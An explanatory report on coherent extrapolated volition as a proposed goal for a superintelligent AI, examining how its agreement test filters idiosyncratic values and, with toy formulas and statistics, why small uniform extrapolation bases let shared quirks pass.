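# The agreement test in coherent extrapolated volition: how it filters out idiosyncratic values in small and large groups

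## What coherent extrapolated volition proposes

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and it would act only where those improved wishes agree. It would not carry out people's requests as they stand or follow a list of principles that its programmers admire. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) while working at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay describes the goal but not how to engineer it, and nobody has built a system that pursues it.

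Yudkowsky worried that programmers might choose a bad goal for an AI powerful enough to settle the future of humanity, and that nobody could undo the mistake. An AI that learned to make humans smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A short list of moral principles would also fail, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and the AI would override every one that the list omitted. He also thought that programmers, whom he called "ordinary shmucks", had no right to a larger say than anyone else. So he looked for a procedure that would refer the choice of goal back to humanity.

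### What Fred asks for and what Fred wants

Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Somebody who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. People make this kind of inference all the time. Yudkowsky's later restatement of the idea, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade, where the sensible thing is to bring the lemonade.

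Fred lacked only one fact. Suppose instead that he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what code a benevolent AI should run. He would need years of education before he could answer, and that education might turn him into any of several different people, each of whom would probably write a different program. Today's Fred might not recognise any of these people. Still, some of his present wishes bear on the question. He does not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips. An extrapolation can therefore give a firm answer to part of a question even when most of it remains uncertain.

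### The four conditions

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want under four conditions, which Yudkowsky gave in deliberately poetic language.

The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more". "Thought faster" covers wishes that would change with more reasoning. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended this condition to include thinking more cleverly as well as for longer.

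The contentious condition is "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind would find that he just hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes some day to hate nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The first two conditions only add information and reasoning, but this one lets one part of Fred overrule another. Yudkowsky defends this by saying that the standard is Fred's own, although the Arbital page concedes a further question about which parts of a self ought to control the others.

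The last condition, "had grown up farther together", accounts for people's influence on one another. Nobody's character develops alone, so the AI would also have to extrapolate this influence, including the social pressures that make people kinder. Only this condition makes one person's extrapolated volition depend on anyone else's, so the wishes that the AI later compares are not independent. Arbital's list of conditions covers knowledge, argument and self-knowledge, but not growing up together.

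Extrapolation will not always give a clear answer, and Yudkowsky named three quantities to describe how it falls short. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

- Spread is unpredictability. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one. If the best anyone can say is that there is a 30% chance, your volition about the banana has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain indignantly that you had wanted one.
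- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the volition to you as you are now. At short distance you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which the answer would look obvious. At long distance you would find the volition blankly incomprehensible.

Muddle, spread and distance can vary separately. A far wiser version of you might want something with complete consistency (little muddle) and near certainty (little spread), and you might still have no idea why (great distance).

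### From one person to everyone

So far this concerns one mind. Yudkowsky did not write out the full procedure as a list, but the essay and its answers to readers' questions imply this order:

1. The programmers choose the extrapolation base, or base for short: the set of people whose volitions the AI will extrapolate and compare.
2. The AI models each mind in the base, and the ways in which these people would affect one another.
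3. It applies the four conditions to the models. The ideal it approximates is a series of upgrades to a real mind: someone inserts new knowledge, has you sit and think for a year, and watches what your opinions become after fifty years of growing up.
4. It compares the extrapolated volitions and looks for coherence, which is strong, clear agreement among many of them that strong disagreement does not counter.
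5. It acts where it finds enough coherence.
6. It leaves the rest open.

Together, the last three steps mean that the AI acts only where extrapolated volitions agree strongly enough. This report calls that rule the "agreement test", a term Yudkowsky did not use. The test depends on both how many people share a wish and how strongly they hold it.

The Arbital page gives the clearest example of the test's purpose. However far the AI extrapolated people's wishes, nearly everyone would want a machine not to turn them into paperclips, so an AI that follows CEV would prevent that. People would still disagree about the best pizza toppings, so the AI would leave that choice alone rather than calculate an average topping or impose the most popular one. According to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, he made a similar point about the word "coherent". It means that the AI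 should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that form a coherent whole, and should keep acceptable options open where extrapolation could reach more than one result. It does not guarantee that all the wishes will fit together.

Yudkowsky thought that a whole population might be easier to predict than one person. An approximate extrapolation might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree to some proposition, even if the AI could not predict which individuals would. That could be enough if all people want is emergency help. The advantage depends on the number of people being extrapolated, so it would be smaller for a small group.

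In a June 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, Yudkowsky (2004) clarified that the AI should ask what extrapolated humankind would decide, which includes what it would want as a special case. People make choices that no ranking of outcomes describes well, such as whether to search for the best option or stop at one that is good enough. He also did not picture the AI as a separate servant trying to satisfy human wishes, because such a servant could succeed by changing people until their wishes were easy to satisfy.

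The base described on Arbital consists of every living human, including small children and members of uncontacted tribes, who cannot support or oppose the project. It excludes the dead and other animals. If they should have a say, the extrapolated volitions of the living can decide to give them one, whereas programmers who included them at the start might lock in a mistake. Yudkowsky adds that "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on without a fight. A commenter on the same page disagreed, arguing that one person will want equal weight for the living, another will want weight according to present influence, and a third will want to count everyone who has ever lived, and that none of these options is obvious enough to end the argument. The agreement test cannot settle the dispute either, because it needs a base before it can run.

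### An initial dynamic

Yudkowsky calls a procedure for extrapolating volition a dynamic. He offered CEV as an *initial dynamic*, the first one the AI runs, which may then choose its own replacement. The AI asks extrapolated humanity what code humanity wants to run. The answer might be an improved CEV, a constitution, or no AI at all. On this view, the programmers don't have to get everything right at the first attempt, as long as what they build is good enough to ask this question.

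This is also why Yudkowsky began with a collective procedure instead of having the AI serve each person's volition separately. If everyone's volition ran on its own, nothing could revise the rules by which they interact, so any error in those rules would be permanent. A vote under a collective procedure can replace it with an individual one, but he saw no way to change an individual procedure into a collective one.

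The starting point still matters even if a successor can be chosen. Yudkowsky admitted that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. The same concern applies to the base, because the people initially in it also choose what comes next, so a small group's peculiarities could pass into the replacement.

### How the idea developed

The aim of keeping programmers' peculiarities out of an AI predates CEV. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) divided the human mind into three layers. The bottom layer holds the complex adaptations that at least 99% of people share. The middle layer holds quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion. The top layer is personality, including all of a person's particular beliefs and ideas. He argued that an AI's morality should ultimately rest on the two lower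 layers, without material from the programmer's own personality.

A year later Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, described the aim as making sure that it does not matter who the programmers are. He compared moral judgements to molecules. Each molecule reflects the individual who made it, but some of its atoms, such as the capacity for sympathy, belong to the whole species, and an AI could work back from the judgements to the shared atoms.

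These early versions filter wishes by the kind of mental material they come from. The 2004 essay has the same aim but filters by agreement, so a deeply personal belief may now count if enough other people would come to share it.

Yudkowsky first called the new version "Collective Volition". He announced it under that name in Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), a June notice that directed readers to the wiki of SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology. Hibbard (2005) was still using the name that December in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*. Yudkowsky joked in the opening lines of his essay on it that the essay would hold until late June, then added that it had lasted two days. He had noticed that he was describing both an initial procedure for asking humanity what it wants and a pleasant arrangement for people to live under. These call for different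 designs, and he decided that CEV should be the initial procedure. He left the earlier passages in place and marked them obsolete.

Yudkowsky kept the core of the idea after that revision. His later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, still directed readers to the essay for the argument against building an AI around whatever its programmers happen to think are good ideas. The Arbital restatement keeps CEV as the ideal target for an AI that people already know how to aim precisely, but advises that the first advanced AI do some limited task instead. CEV might then be what everyone agrees to try next. Recent writers treat CEV as a forerunner but depart from it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, drops the assumption that flourishing extrapolates to a single coherent end point. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV has no standard of correctness beyond what humanity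 would want.

### Two kinds of idiosyncrasy

Yudkowsky explained his preference for a very wide base with a thought experiment. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who could build such an AI and were cautious enough to fear their own errors. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew writing the same program. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless because he would refuse. They need advice that he could accept and would want them to follow in turn. So they would tell him to distrust his present self and extrapolate a wiser one. Since even the wiser self might carry "the stamp of my mistakes", as Yudkowsky says of his own case, they would also tell him to include the whole world.

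Extrapolation and the agreement test deal with different faults. Extrapolation removes some errors before the AI compares people with one another, so the agreement test doesn't have to filter them out. The Arbital page imagines a person who wants green shoes outlawed and believes the motive is goodness of heart. If this person could see a printout of their own emotions, they would find a good deal of bitterness towards people in green shoes and would change their mind.

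The agreement test matters for wishes that extrapolation does not remove. An idiosyncrasy here is a wish that survives extrapolation in one person or group but that most of humanity, extrapolated in the same way, would not share. Suppose the person who wants green shoes banned learned every relevant fact, recognized their own bitterness, and still wanted the ban. If that person is one member of a large and varied base, nearly everyone else will be indifferent or opposed, so the AI will find no coherence and will not ban green shoes.

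But a whole base can share a quirk. To argue against writing values directly into a machine, Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would supposedly have programmed a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. Suppose instead that the Greeks run CEV on a base of Greek warriors, and that the wish for glorious death survives extrapolation in all of them. The AI finds strong agreement and acts on it. Within that base, the wish for death in battle looks just like the wish not to become paperclips. The AI would need the opinions of people outside the base to tell the two apart, and it never models those people. Does the agreement test still catch quirks when the AI consults only a few people who are alike?

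## How the agreement test decides whether to act

Whether the idiosyncratic values of a small, uniform base pass the agreement test depends on what counts as agreement and how much of it the AI needs. Section 3.1 of Yudkowsky's essay gives rules for two quantities, coherence and influence. Coherence is the agreement itself, and influence is his word for whatever the AI does to the world in pursuit of goals on which extrapolated volitions agree. The more influence the AI would exert, the more coherence it needs. Yudkowsky gave no formula or numbers for the threshold, so the rules give the direction of each factor's effect but not its size.

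### What raises and lowers coherence

Coherence rises as more people actively agree with a wish and falls as more people actively disagree. People with no view don't affect it. Coherence also rises when supporters hold the wish more firmly, with what Yudkowsky called "stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". A calm person whose view would survive decades of further thought might therefore count for as much as an angry one.

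The supporters' volitions should also be free of muddle and spread, but only "in the domain of agreement". Someone with inconsistent wishes about bananas can still count in full on whether a machine should turn them into paperclips. Muddle weakens opposition too, so opponents who would also complain if they got their way have less power to block action.

These rules make the test different from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of humanity with a strong, unmuddled preference against something might prevail over 60% with a minor, muddled preference for it. Suppose 60% of people would slightly like music to play in every street, though many of them would complain once it started, while 10% would find it unbearable and have no doubts about that. A referendum would approve the music by six votes to one, but the agreement test might well reject it, because the majority hardly cares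 and doesn't quite know what it wants.

A further rule makes the test favour inaction: "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." An opponent should count for more than a supporter who feels equally strongly and thinks equally clearly. Yudkowsky did not argue for this at length, but he wrote that the first version of CEV should be conservative about saying "yes" and listen carefully for "no". The likely reason is that people can still pursue a goal themselves if the AI does not act, but they may be unable to undo what a superintelligence has done.

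Holding back can also do harm. Suppose that, after extrapolation, most people would want to end ageing, but a determined minority would still believe that death is good for people. If the minority can block the AI, everyone else goes on dying of old age. Giving opponents extra weight protects people from unwanted interference but also denies some of them help they want. How much weight to add depends on which is worse, interfering wrongly or failing to help, and the essay leaves that judgement open.

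### A toy version of the rule

A formula makes it easier to see how the rules combine. The one below is this report's own illustration, and Yudkowsky proposed nothing so definite. The AI acts on a proposal if

(F − kA) / N ≥ T

- F is the total support. For each supporter, multiply the strength of the wish by its clarity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and add up the results. Clarity is 1 for a wish with no muddle or spread.
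- A is the total opposition, worked out in the same way.
- k is the extra weight on opposition. It is greater than 1, because countering coherence should be easier than creating it.
- N is the number of people in the base.
- T is the threshold.

Suppose the majority in the 60/10 case has a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, the minority has 1 for both, and k is 2. Support per member of the base is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06. Opposition is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.10, or 0.20 after multiplying by k. The score is 0.06 − 0.20 = −0.14, so the AI does not act under any positive threshold.

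The majority would lose here even without the extra weight, because the score with k at 1 would still be negative, at −0.04. Raising k lets a smaller minority block the majority. If everyone in the minority is strongly and clearly opposed, it takes 6% of humanity to bring the majority's 0.06 down to zero when k is 1, and 3% when k is 2.

If everyone takes a side with a strength and clarity of 1, the test becomes a supermajority rule in which the share of people who must agree is (k + T) / (k + 1). With k at 2 and the threshold T at 0, that share is two thirds. Raising T to 0.5 increases it to about 83%. People with no view make the threshold harder to reach, because they add to N without adding to F. If 10% of humanity passionately wants something and nobody else cares, the score is only 0.10.

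To add up strengths, the AI needs a common scale for comparing different people's feelings, but Yudkowsky did not supply one. The toy rule caps strength at 1, so nobody can count for more than one full supporter. Without a cap, a few people with extremely strong feelings could outweigh millions of others. Arbital has the AI extrapolate everyone "with equal weight", which suggests a similar limit, but the page does not explain how equal weight fits with counting strong preferences for more than weak ones.

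### Why "don't" needs less agreement than "do this"

Yudkowsky wanted the threshold to vary with what the AI is about to do, rather than be the single number assumed so far. The AI would need a great deal of consensus to steer humanity into a narrow slice of the possible future, where one specific thing happens, and the narrower the slice, the more consensus it would need. It would need little consensus to keep humanity out of a narrow slice, and even less as the slice gets narrower. The AI may also heed a warning about a narrow slice from more distant future selves, whose reasons present-day people would find harder to follow.

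The two halves of this rule fit together if you consider how many futures an action rules out. Preventing a solar system full of paperclips rules out one peculiar outcome, while making everyone live in one particular kind of city rules out almost every outcome. On this reading, the wording of a wish doesn't matter, so somebody who wants the AI to forbid every way of life except their own is asking it to steer, even if they phrase the request as a prohibition.

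This also favors modest proposals. Suppose nearly everyone would want longer lives, but some want 120 years, some want a thousand and some want no limit. They agree on "longer than now", which leaves many futures open, but not on an exact figure. The looser proposal would attract more support than one with an exact figure, and would need less. Applying this in practice would require a way to measure the size of a slice of possible futures, which the essay doesn't provide. Any such measure would depend on how one divides up and weighs those futures.

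Distance, muddle and spread should also weaken an instruction to act faster than an instruction not to act. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI extrapolates people so far that they become incomprehensible to their present selves, and finds an 80% probability that these distant selves place a huge value on cheesecake. He thought this would be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. The distant selves should have strong power to stop actions and much weaker power to order them.

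The toy rule can reproduce this if it discounts distant wishes at two different rates. Suppose every distant self values cheesecake with a strength of 1, the 80% probability counts as a clarity of 0.8, and nobody objects. The undiscounted score is then 0.8. If the rule multiplies this by 0.1 for promoting cheesecake and by 0.9 for protecting it, the scores become 0.08 and 0.72. With a threshold of 0.5 for steering and 0.1 for preventing, the AI protects cheesecake but does not promote it. All of these values are invented, but they show that the discount is what stops the AI from promoting cheesecake, since the undiscounted score would have cleared the 0.5 threshold.

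Sometimes spread and muddle are too great for any discount to handle. Yudkowsky wanted the young AI to then leave the problem pending rather than guess, and to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

### How a small minority can prevail

A low threshold for prevention gives small groups power. The Arbital page defends this with the example of animal welfare. It argues that most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small minority that strongly opposes it should be able to prevent it. An animal-rights activist would then have no need to seize control of the AI. The page describes this as a kind of bargaining, in which people can use their limited influence on what matters most to them.

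A minority cannot protect animals just by blocking the AI, because when the AI doesn't act, people who want to hurt animals remain free to do so. The AI has to stop those people, and this requires positive agreement. Suppose 5% of humanity wants protection, with full strength and clarity, and another 10% mildly objects, with a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5. If objections are weighted by k = 2, the score is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03. The AI protects the animals only if the threshold for prevention is 0.03 or lower.

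The same calculation applies to a campaign to ban green shoes. One person who wanted the ban could not get it, because one wish divided by eight billion people is practically zero. But if 5% of humanity wanted the ban after extrapolation and 10% mildly objected, the score would be 0.03, the same as for the animal campaign. A threshold low enough to let the AI protect the animals would also let it ban the shoes.

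The arithmetic is the same for a moral conviction and a shared quirk. The results could still differ if a ban on green shoes closed off more of the future than a ban on cruelty does, although that depends on the missing measure of slices. More plausibly, people would object more strongly to losing their shoes, or to pointless bans in general. If the 10% objected three times as strongly, their opposition would count for 0.06 and the ban would fail. So a varied base protects people from a minority's quirk only when enough of them object to it. If everyone else is indifferent, one eccentric will still fail, but a faction may succeed if the threshold for prevention is very low.

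### Second thoughts about the rules

In section 3.3 of the same essay, Yudkowsky withdrew his full support for these rules. He wrote that section after deciding that CEV should be an initial dynamic, and in it he reclassified the rules as "auxiliary dynamics", meaning optional features of a pleasant arrangement for people to live under. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not make that dynamic too hard to replace.

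Yudkowsky worried that a demanding rule would be hard to replace, even with a better one. Suppose the programmers set k, the weight on opposition, at 2 and the threshold at 0.5, and humanity, once extrapolated, would see that this was a mistake. If 80% of people fully support a better rule and 20% fully oppose it, the score is 0.8 − (2 × 0.2) = 0.4. The change fails, and everyone stays with the programmers' first guess. Yudkowsky called this "inertial mud" and feared that the rules might "require unrealistic unanimity" before people could move to better ones. His main example was a requirement to compromise, which is almost impossible to abolish if the decision to abolish it must itself be a compromise. He would have liked to live in a world that required compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, so that a sufficiently strong win might rewrite the whole procedure.

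He had more general reasons for keeping auxiliary features out of the starting code. They add complexity and are guesses, so each one is another chance to make a mistake. A decent initial dynamic should also be able to determine which of them people would want. Some are also easier to add later than to remove.

These are good reasons, but they conflict with the caution in section 3.1. Replacing the procedure is probably the most consequential thing the AI could ever do, and it may close off more of the future than any single policy, so the earlier rules would require more agreement for it than for any other action. The later reasoning implies that this requirement should be lower.

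Yudkowsky thought that a forecast of roughly 80% agreement might be enough for the AI to write the procedure's successor. This is the closest the essay comes to giving a figure for that step, but it is hardly a threshold, because he was illustrating how accurately a whole population's views might be predicted. Still, it shows that he could imagine replacing the procedure with about a fifth of humanity not in agreement.

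Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky wrote as if CEV did hold majority votes. He imagined that only 20% of people turn out to be kind, and that the other 80% would accept a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them. He wrote that "the vote passes" because the rule does the 80% no harm. Under section 3.1 it might not pass, because the minority's strong opposition should outweigh the majority's weak support. If the 80% support the rule with a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5, and the 20% oppose it with 1 for both, the toy score is 0.08 − 0.40 = −0.32. When a reader said the scenario made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky answered that if most of extrapolated humanity does not recognise some inalienable right, "the extrapolated majority might win". He did not mention the strength of the minority's feelings.

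The later Arbital version drops most of the detailed rules but keeps the idea behind them. The AI acts to whatever extent "most existing humans", once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. According to the page, this is not necessarily a majority vote, since a few people with a strong preference can balance many with a weak one. The page also revisits the selfish majority, now 90% of humanity, and adds the assumption that they gain so much from their power over others that their preference outweighs even a strong objection from the rest. Without that assumption, weighting preferences by strength might have given the minority its way. The page has no equivalent of k, no scale of slices and no separate discounts for "do this" and "don't". The AI still needs a threshold, and "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

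### Many people or most people

"Most" also bears on an ambiguity in the original definition, which leaves unclear whether coherence depends on the number of people who agree or on their share of the group. Yudkowsky defined coherence as strong agreement between "many" extrapolated volitions, and wrote that it increases as "more humans" actively agree. Taken literally, this means a billion people in agreement would be more coherent than a thousand, regardless of the size of the group. But his examples all use shares, such as 60% against 10%, 80% against 20%, or the possible tyranny of a 95% majority.

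The toy rule uses a share, because it divides by N. A count version would skip the division and require F − kA to reach a fixed number of people. The table below compares the two for bases of different sizes. In each base, 90% of members support a proposal and 10% oppose it, everyone has full strength and clarity, and k is 2. The thresholds, again invented, are a net billion people for the count and 0.5 for the share.

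| Size of base | F − kA | Count version (needs 1 billion) | Share version (needs 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5.6 billion | acts | 0.7, acts |
| 1,000 | 700 | does not act | 0.7, acts |
| 10 | 7 | does not act | 0.7, acts |

The test requires a share of the group to agree, so ten people can authorise the AI to act as easily as eight billion can. If it required a fixed number of people instead, a small group could hardly ever authorise action, however united it was.

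Yudkowsky had little reason to notice the difference between a count and a share. He intended the base to be all of humanity, and any count can be restated as a share while the size of the base stays the same. For example, a net billion out of eight billion people is a score of 0.125. The two versions can give different results only when the size of the base changes.

Neither a count nor a share is obviously right for every base. A count gives weight to the number of people behind a wish, which suits a test meant to stop a handful of people from imposing their views. But a fixed number becomes easier to reach as the base grows. In a base of eight billion, a billion passionate supporters could meet the threshold while seven billion people had no view, and few would call that agreement among humanity. A share avoids this problem but doesn't reflect how many people the AI left out.

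A third possibility is to keep humanity as the denominator even when the AI consults fewer people. The percentages in the essay are mostly percentages of humanity, and Arbital refers to "most existing humans", not to most members of the base. If N meant the world's population, a thousand people who agreed completely would score about one ten-millionth, so a small base would fail the test just as it does with a count. But both texts assume that the base is everyone alive, so their wording can't show what either would require of a smaller one. Arbital's everyday example of helping a group involves only two people. If both ask for juice and you can bring just one kind, you should bring a kind they both like. The small size of the group would not be a reason to refuse.

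People who favour a smaller base have tended to assume, without saying so, that the test requires agreement from a share of the group. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a forum post that proposes extrapolating the volition of a select group such as Nobel Prize winners, restates the rules of section 3.1 but changes "many" volitions to "multiple", a far easier condition to meet. It then argues that a small group would make it easier to get any output from the AI, because the members would be fairly alike, with similar ideas and few directly conflicting goals, which would reduce muddle and spread.

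The post is right that output would come more easily if agreement is measured as a share, but its explanation doesn't clearly distinguish opposition between people from muddle and spread. Yudkowsky defined muddle and spread as properties of one person's volition, and a Nobel Prize winner might be as inconsistent as anyone else. Choosing people who think alike directly reduces opposition. In the toy rule, this drives A towards zero without changing each member's clarity, so the score rises because the people who would have objected are no longer in the base.

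If the base consists of three hundred ancient Greek warriors who all want glorious death in battle, and each holds the wish with full strength and clarity, their score as a share is 1, the highest that the toy rule allows. If the rule used a count instead, or a share of all humanity, the wish would fall far short of the threshold. Their wish not to be turned into paperclips would also fall short, so the AI would do nothing for them.

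## What a varied base filters out and a uniform base lets through

The three hundred warriors get their glorious deaths because nobody in their base would object. Yudkowsky expected a different result from a base of all humanity. When readers asked how the AI would force people's volitions to agree, he replied that it wouldn't, and that there were "nonobvious reasons" why many wishes would agree anyway.

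### Why hatreds cancel

Some disagreements would disappear during extrapolation, as people corrected their mistakes and lost impulses they wished they did not have. Yudkowsky also thought that some of the remaining wishes combine better than others. He wrote that Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other, as do Israelis and Palestinians, and India and Pakistan. These hatreds have different targets, so they work against each other. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up "like the photons in a laser". He joked that love obeys Bose-Einstein statistics, which let any number of particles share a state, while hatred obeys Fermi-Dirac statistics, which let no two particles do so.

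The toy rule gives the same result in a simple case. Suppose the base is Belfast, half Catholic and half Protestant, and after extrapolation each half still wants to drive the other out, with full strength and clarity. If opposition counts double, the Catholic proposal scores 0.5 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.5, and so does the Protestant one. If everyone also wants all the city's children to grow up unharmed, that wish scores 1.

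Whether two opposing hatreds cancel depends partly on how many people hold each. India has roughly six times as many people as Pakistan. Imagine a base of just these two countries in which, contrary to fact, everyone wishes the other country harm at full strength. India's wish would score about 0.57, which would pass even the threshold of 0.5 used earlier for steering. In a base of everyone, Indians are about 18% and Pakistanis about 3%, so the score drops to about 0.12 even if nobody else cares. It falls below zero if more than another 6% of humanity fully objects.

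A varied base weakens a hatred because the people it targets object and everyone else dilutes the support for it. Dilution alone would filter out the hatred in Belfast, since a few hundred thousand people are too small a share of eight billion to be noticeable.

Goodwill, too, adds up only where people agree on what would be good for everyone. A missionary who wants to save every soul and an atheist who wants to free everyone from religion both mean well, but their wishes conflict as directly as the two hatreds in Belfast.

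### Predicting many people at once

A large base also makes the AI's forecasts more reliable. The reasoning behind Yudkowsky's range of 78% to 82%, at 99% confidence, is the same as for an opinion poll. Suppose the AI gives each person an 80% chance of agreeing, and its errors about different people are unrelated. Unexpected agreements and unexpected refusals will largely balance out, and about 2,650 people would be enough to produce a range as narrow as his.

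With eight billion people and unrelated errors, the range would extend only about a thousandth of a percentage point either side of 80%. His much wider range allows for errors that affect many people at once, such as misjudging how much religious belief would change if people lived longer. With twelve people, the AI could predict with 99% confidence only that between six and twelve of them would agree.

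Personal details matter less in a large base for the same reason. Yudkowsky suggested that most such details might only add to spread, or might agree too little with the rest of humanity to be worth extrapolating. He even thought that very crude models of individuals might correctly predict some of what humanity wants. In a base of twelve, each person's peculiarities make up a twelfth of the result. If all twelve share a peculiarity, a better forecast will only make the AI more certain that they want it.

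### What enemies would advise each other

The al-Qaeda programmers arrive at a world-wide base without using statistics, by looking for advice that their atheistic American counterpart would also accept. This requirement rules out telling him to consult only Muslims.

Yudkowsky generalizes the point with a man called Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. Anyone may advise the programmer, but the programmer deletes the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. Dennis therefore can't usefully recommend handing the world to himself, because he can't make sure that he is the one who benefits. The best general principle he can offer is to ignore people who make such demands.

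The al-Qaeda programmers still worry because only a quarter of the world is Muslim. They would ask the American to extrapolate people to medium distance, far enough for long education and argument to change their minds, even over the muddled opposition of their nearer selves. They expect everyone to have seen the truth of Islam by then. The American can accept this advice while expecting a different outcome. Neither side has to admit that it might be wrong about religion in particular, as long as each believes its view would win over people who knew more. Yudkowsky imagines that at long distance, where volitions become incomprehensible, the two sides would shrug and leave the matter to everyone's medium-distance selves.

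This is a good argument for people who already fear their own mistakes, and Yudkowsky stipulates that these terrorists do. He admits he doesn't know whether projects that morally cautious would still have anything to fight over. A less cautious group could reject the argument. So could a group that expected to lose in a worldwide base, since it would have good reason to consult only its own members.

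### Belfast with one side missing

If only the Catholics of Belfast are in the base, their proposal to drive out the Protestants scores 1, up from −0.5 when the whole city was consulted. The score rises even though no Catholic supports the proposal more strongly than before.

Extrapolation has the same chance to remove the hatred in either base. If the hatred depends on a false belief about Protestants, the AI will correct the belief. If the Catholics wish they hated less, the AI will take that into account too. But in the mixed base, the Protestants' opposition blocks any hatred that is left. In the one-sided base, only Catholics could object, and they would have to do so on behalf of people whose wishes the AI is not counting.

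Some Catholics might oppose the proposal out of concern for the Protestants. With opposition counting double, the proposal would score below zero if more than a third of the Catholics fully opposed it. A group that cared this much about outsiders might also bring them into the base. But until it did, the Protestants' protection would depend entirely on the goodwill of their enemies, whereas in the mixed base they could block the proposal themselves.

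A base of one Catholic and one Protestant gives the same result as the whole city. Each still wants to drive out the other's community, and each proposal still scores −0.5. Two people who disagree can therefore filter out a hatred that a hundred thousand people on the same side would let through. Groups are often both small and uniform, but these are separate faults, and we can calculate how much each one matters.

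### Twelve strangers and twelve friends

In the supermajority form of the toy rule, opposition counts double and the threshold is zero, so two thirds of the base must agree. In a base of twelve, that is eight people.

First take twelve people drawn at random from all humanity, so that one member's wish tells you nothing about another's. If 10% of humanity has some wish, the chance that at least eight of the twelve have it is the sum, for j from 8 to 12, of

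C(12, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(12 − j)

where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from twelve. The total is about 0.0000034, or roughly three chances in a million. So even a very small base can filter out an uncommon wish, provided that its members are independent.

It does worse with a wish that is common but short of a majority. If 40% of humanity has the wish, it passes among the twelve about 6% of the time. A larger base would solve that problem, because among 120 independent people the wish would need eighty supporters, and the chance of finding that many is about three in a billion.

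Now suppose that the twelve resemble one another, as friends or colleagues do. The correlation r measures how strongly. At r = 0 the members are independent, and at r = 1 they all want the same thing. At r = 0.5, if 10% of humanity has a wish, learning that one member of the group has it raises the chance that any other member does from 10% to 55%.

The usual way to calculate the result is the beta-binomial model, which works in two steps. It first gives the whole group its own rate of having the wish, drawn at random from a beta distribution whose average is the rate in humanity. Each member then has the wish or not, independently, at the group's rate. The beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, which satisfy

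a / (a + b) = the rate in humanity

1 / (a + b + 1) = r

For a rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.9. The rate then varies widely between groups. It is below 1% in about six groups out of ten, so hardly anyone there has the wish, and above two thirds in about one group out of twenty.

With this much resemblance, the 10% wish passes in a group of twelve about 5.8% of the time, compared with three times in a million for twelve strangers. Because the members are alike, a wish that one of them has is likely to be shared by most of them, even though nobody chose the group for having that wish.

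Enlarging the group hardly helps. As the number of members grows without limit, the chance of passing falls only from 5.8% to about 4.8%. A larger sample gives a better estimate of what a group wants, but if more than two thirds of the group have the wish, the estimate just confirms that.

The correlation of 0.5 is invented, and the results depend on it. At a correlation of 0.1, the 10% wish passes about 0.3% of the time in a group of twelve and about 0.01% of the time in an unlimited group. A larger group does help when members resemble each other only weakly, but 0.3% is still about nine hundred times the figure for independent members. The correlation also varies from wish to wish. Twelve monks may have almost identical views on prayer but be no more alike than twelve strangers in their taste for cheesecake.

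### How many people a uniform base is worth

The same idea gives a simple measure of how much information agreement within a uniform base carries. This measure, the effective size, is the number of independent people whose agreement would carry as much.

Score each of n members 1 if they have the wish and 0 if they do not, and let v be the variance of one member's score. If the members were independent, the variance of their total would be nv. Resemblance adds a covariance of rv for every ordered pair of members, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs. The variance of the total is therefore

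nv + n(n − 1)rv = nv × (1 + (n − 1)r)

To get the variance of the group's average, divide by n²:

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent people has a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective size:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

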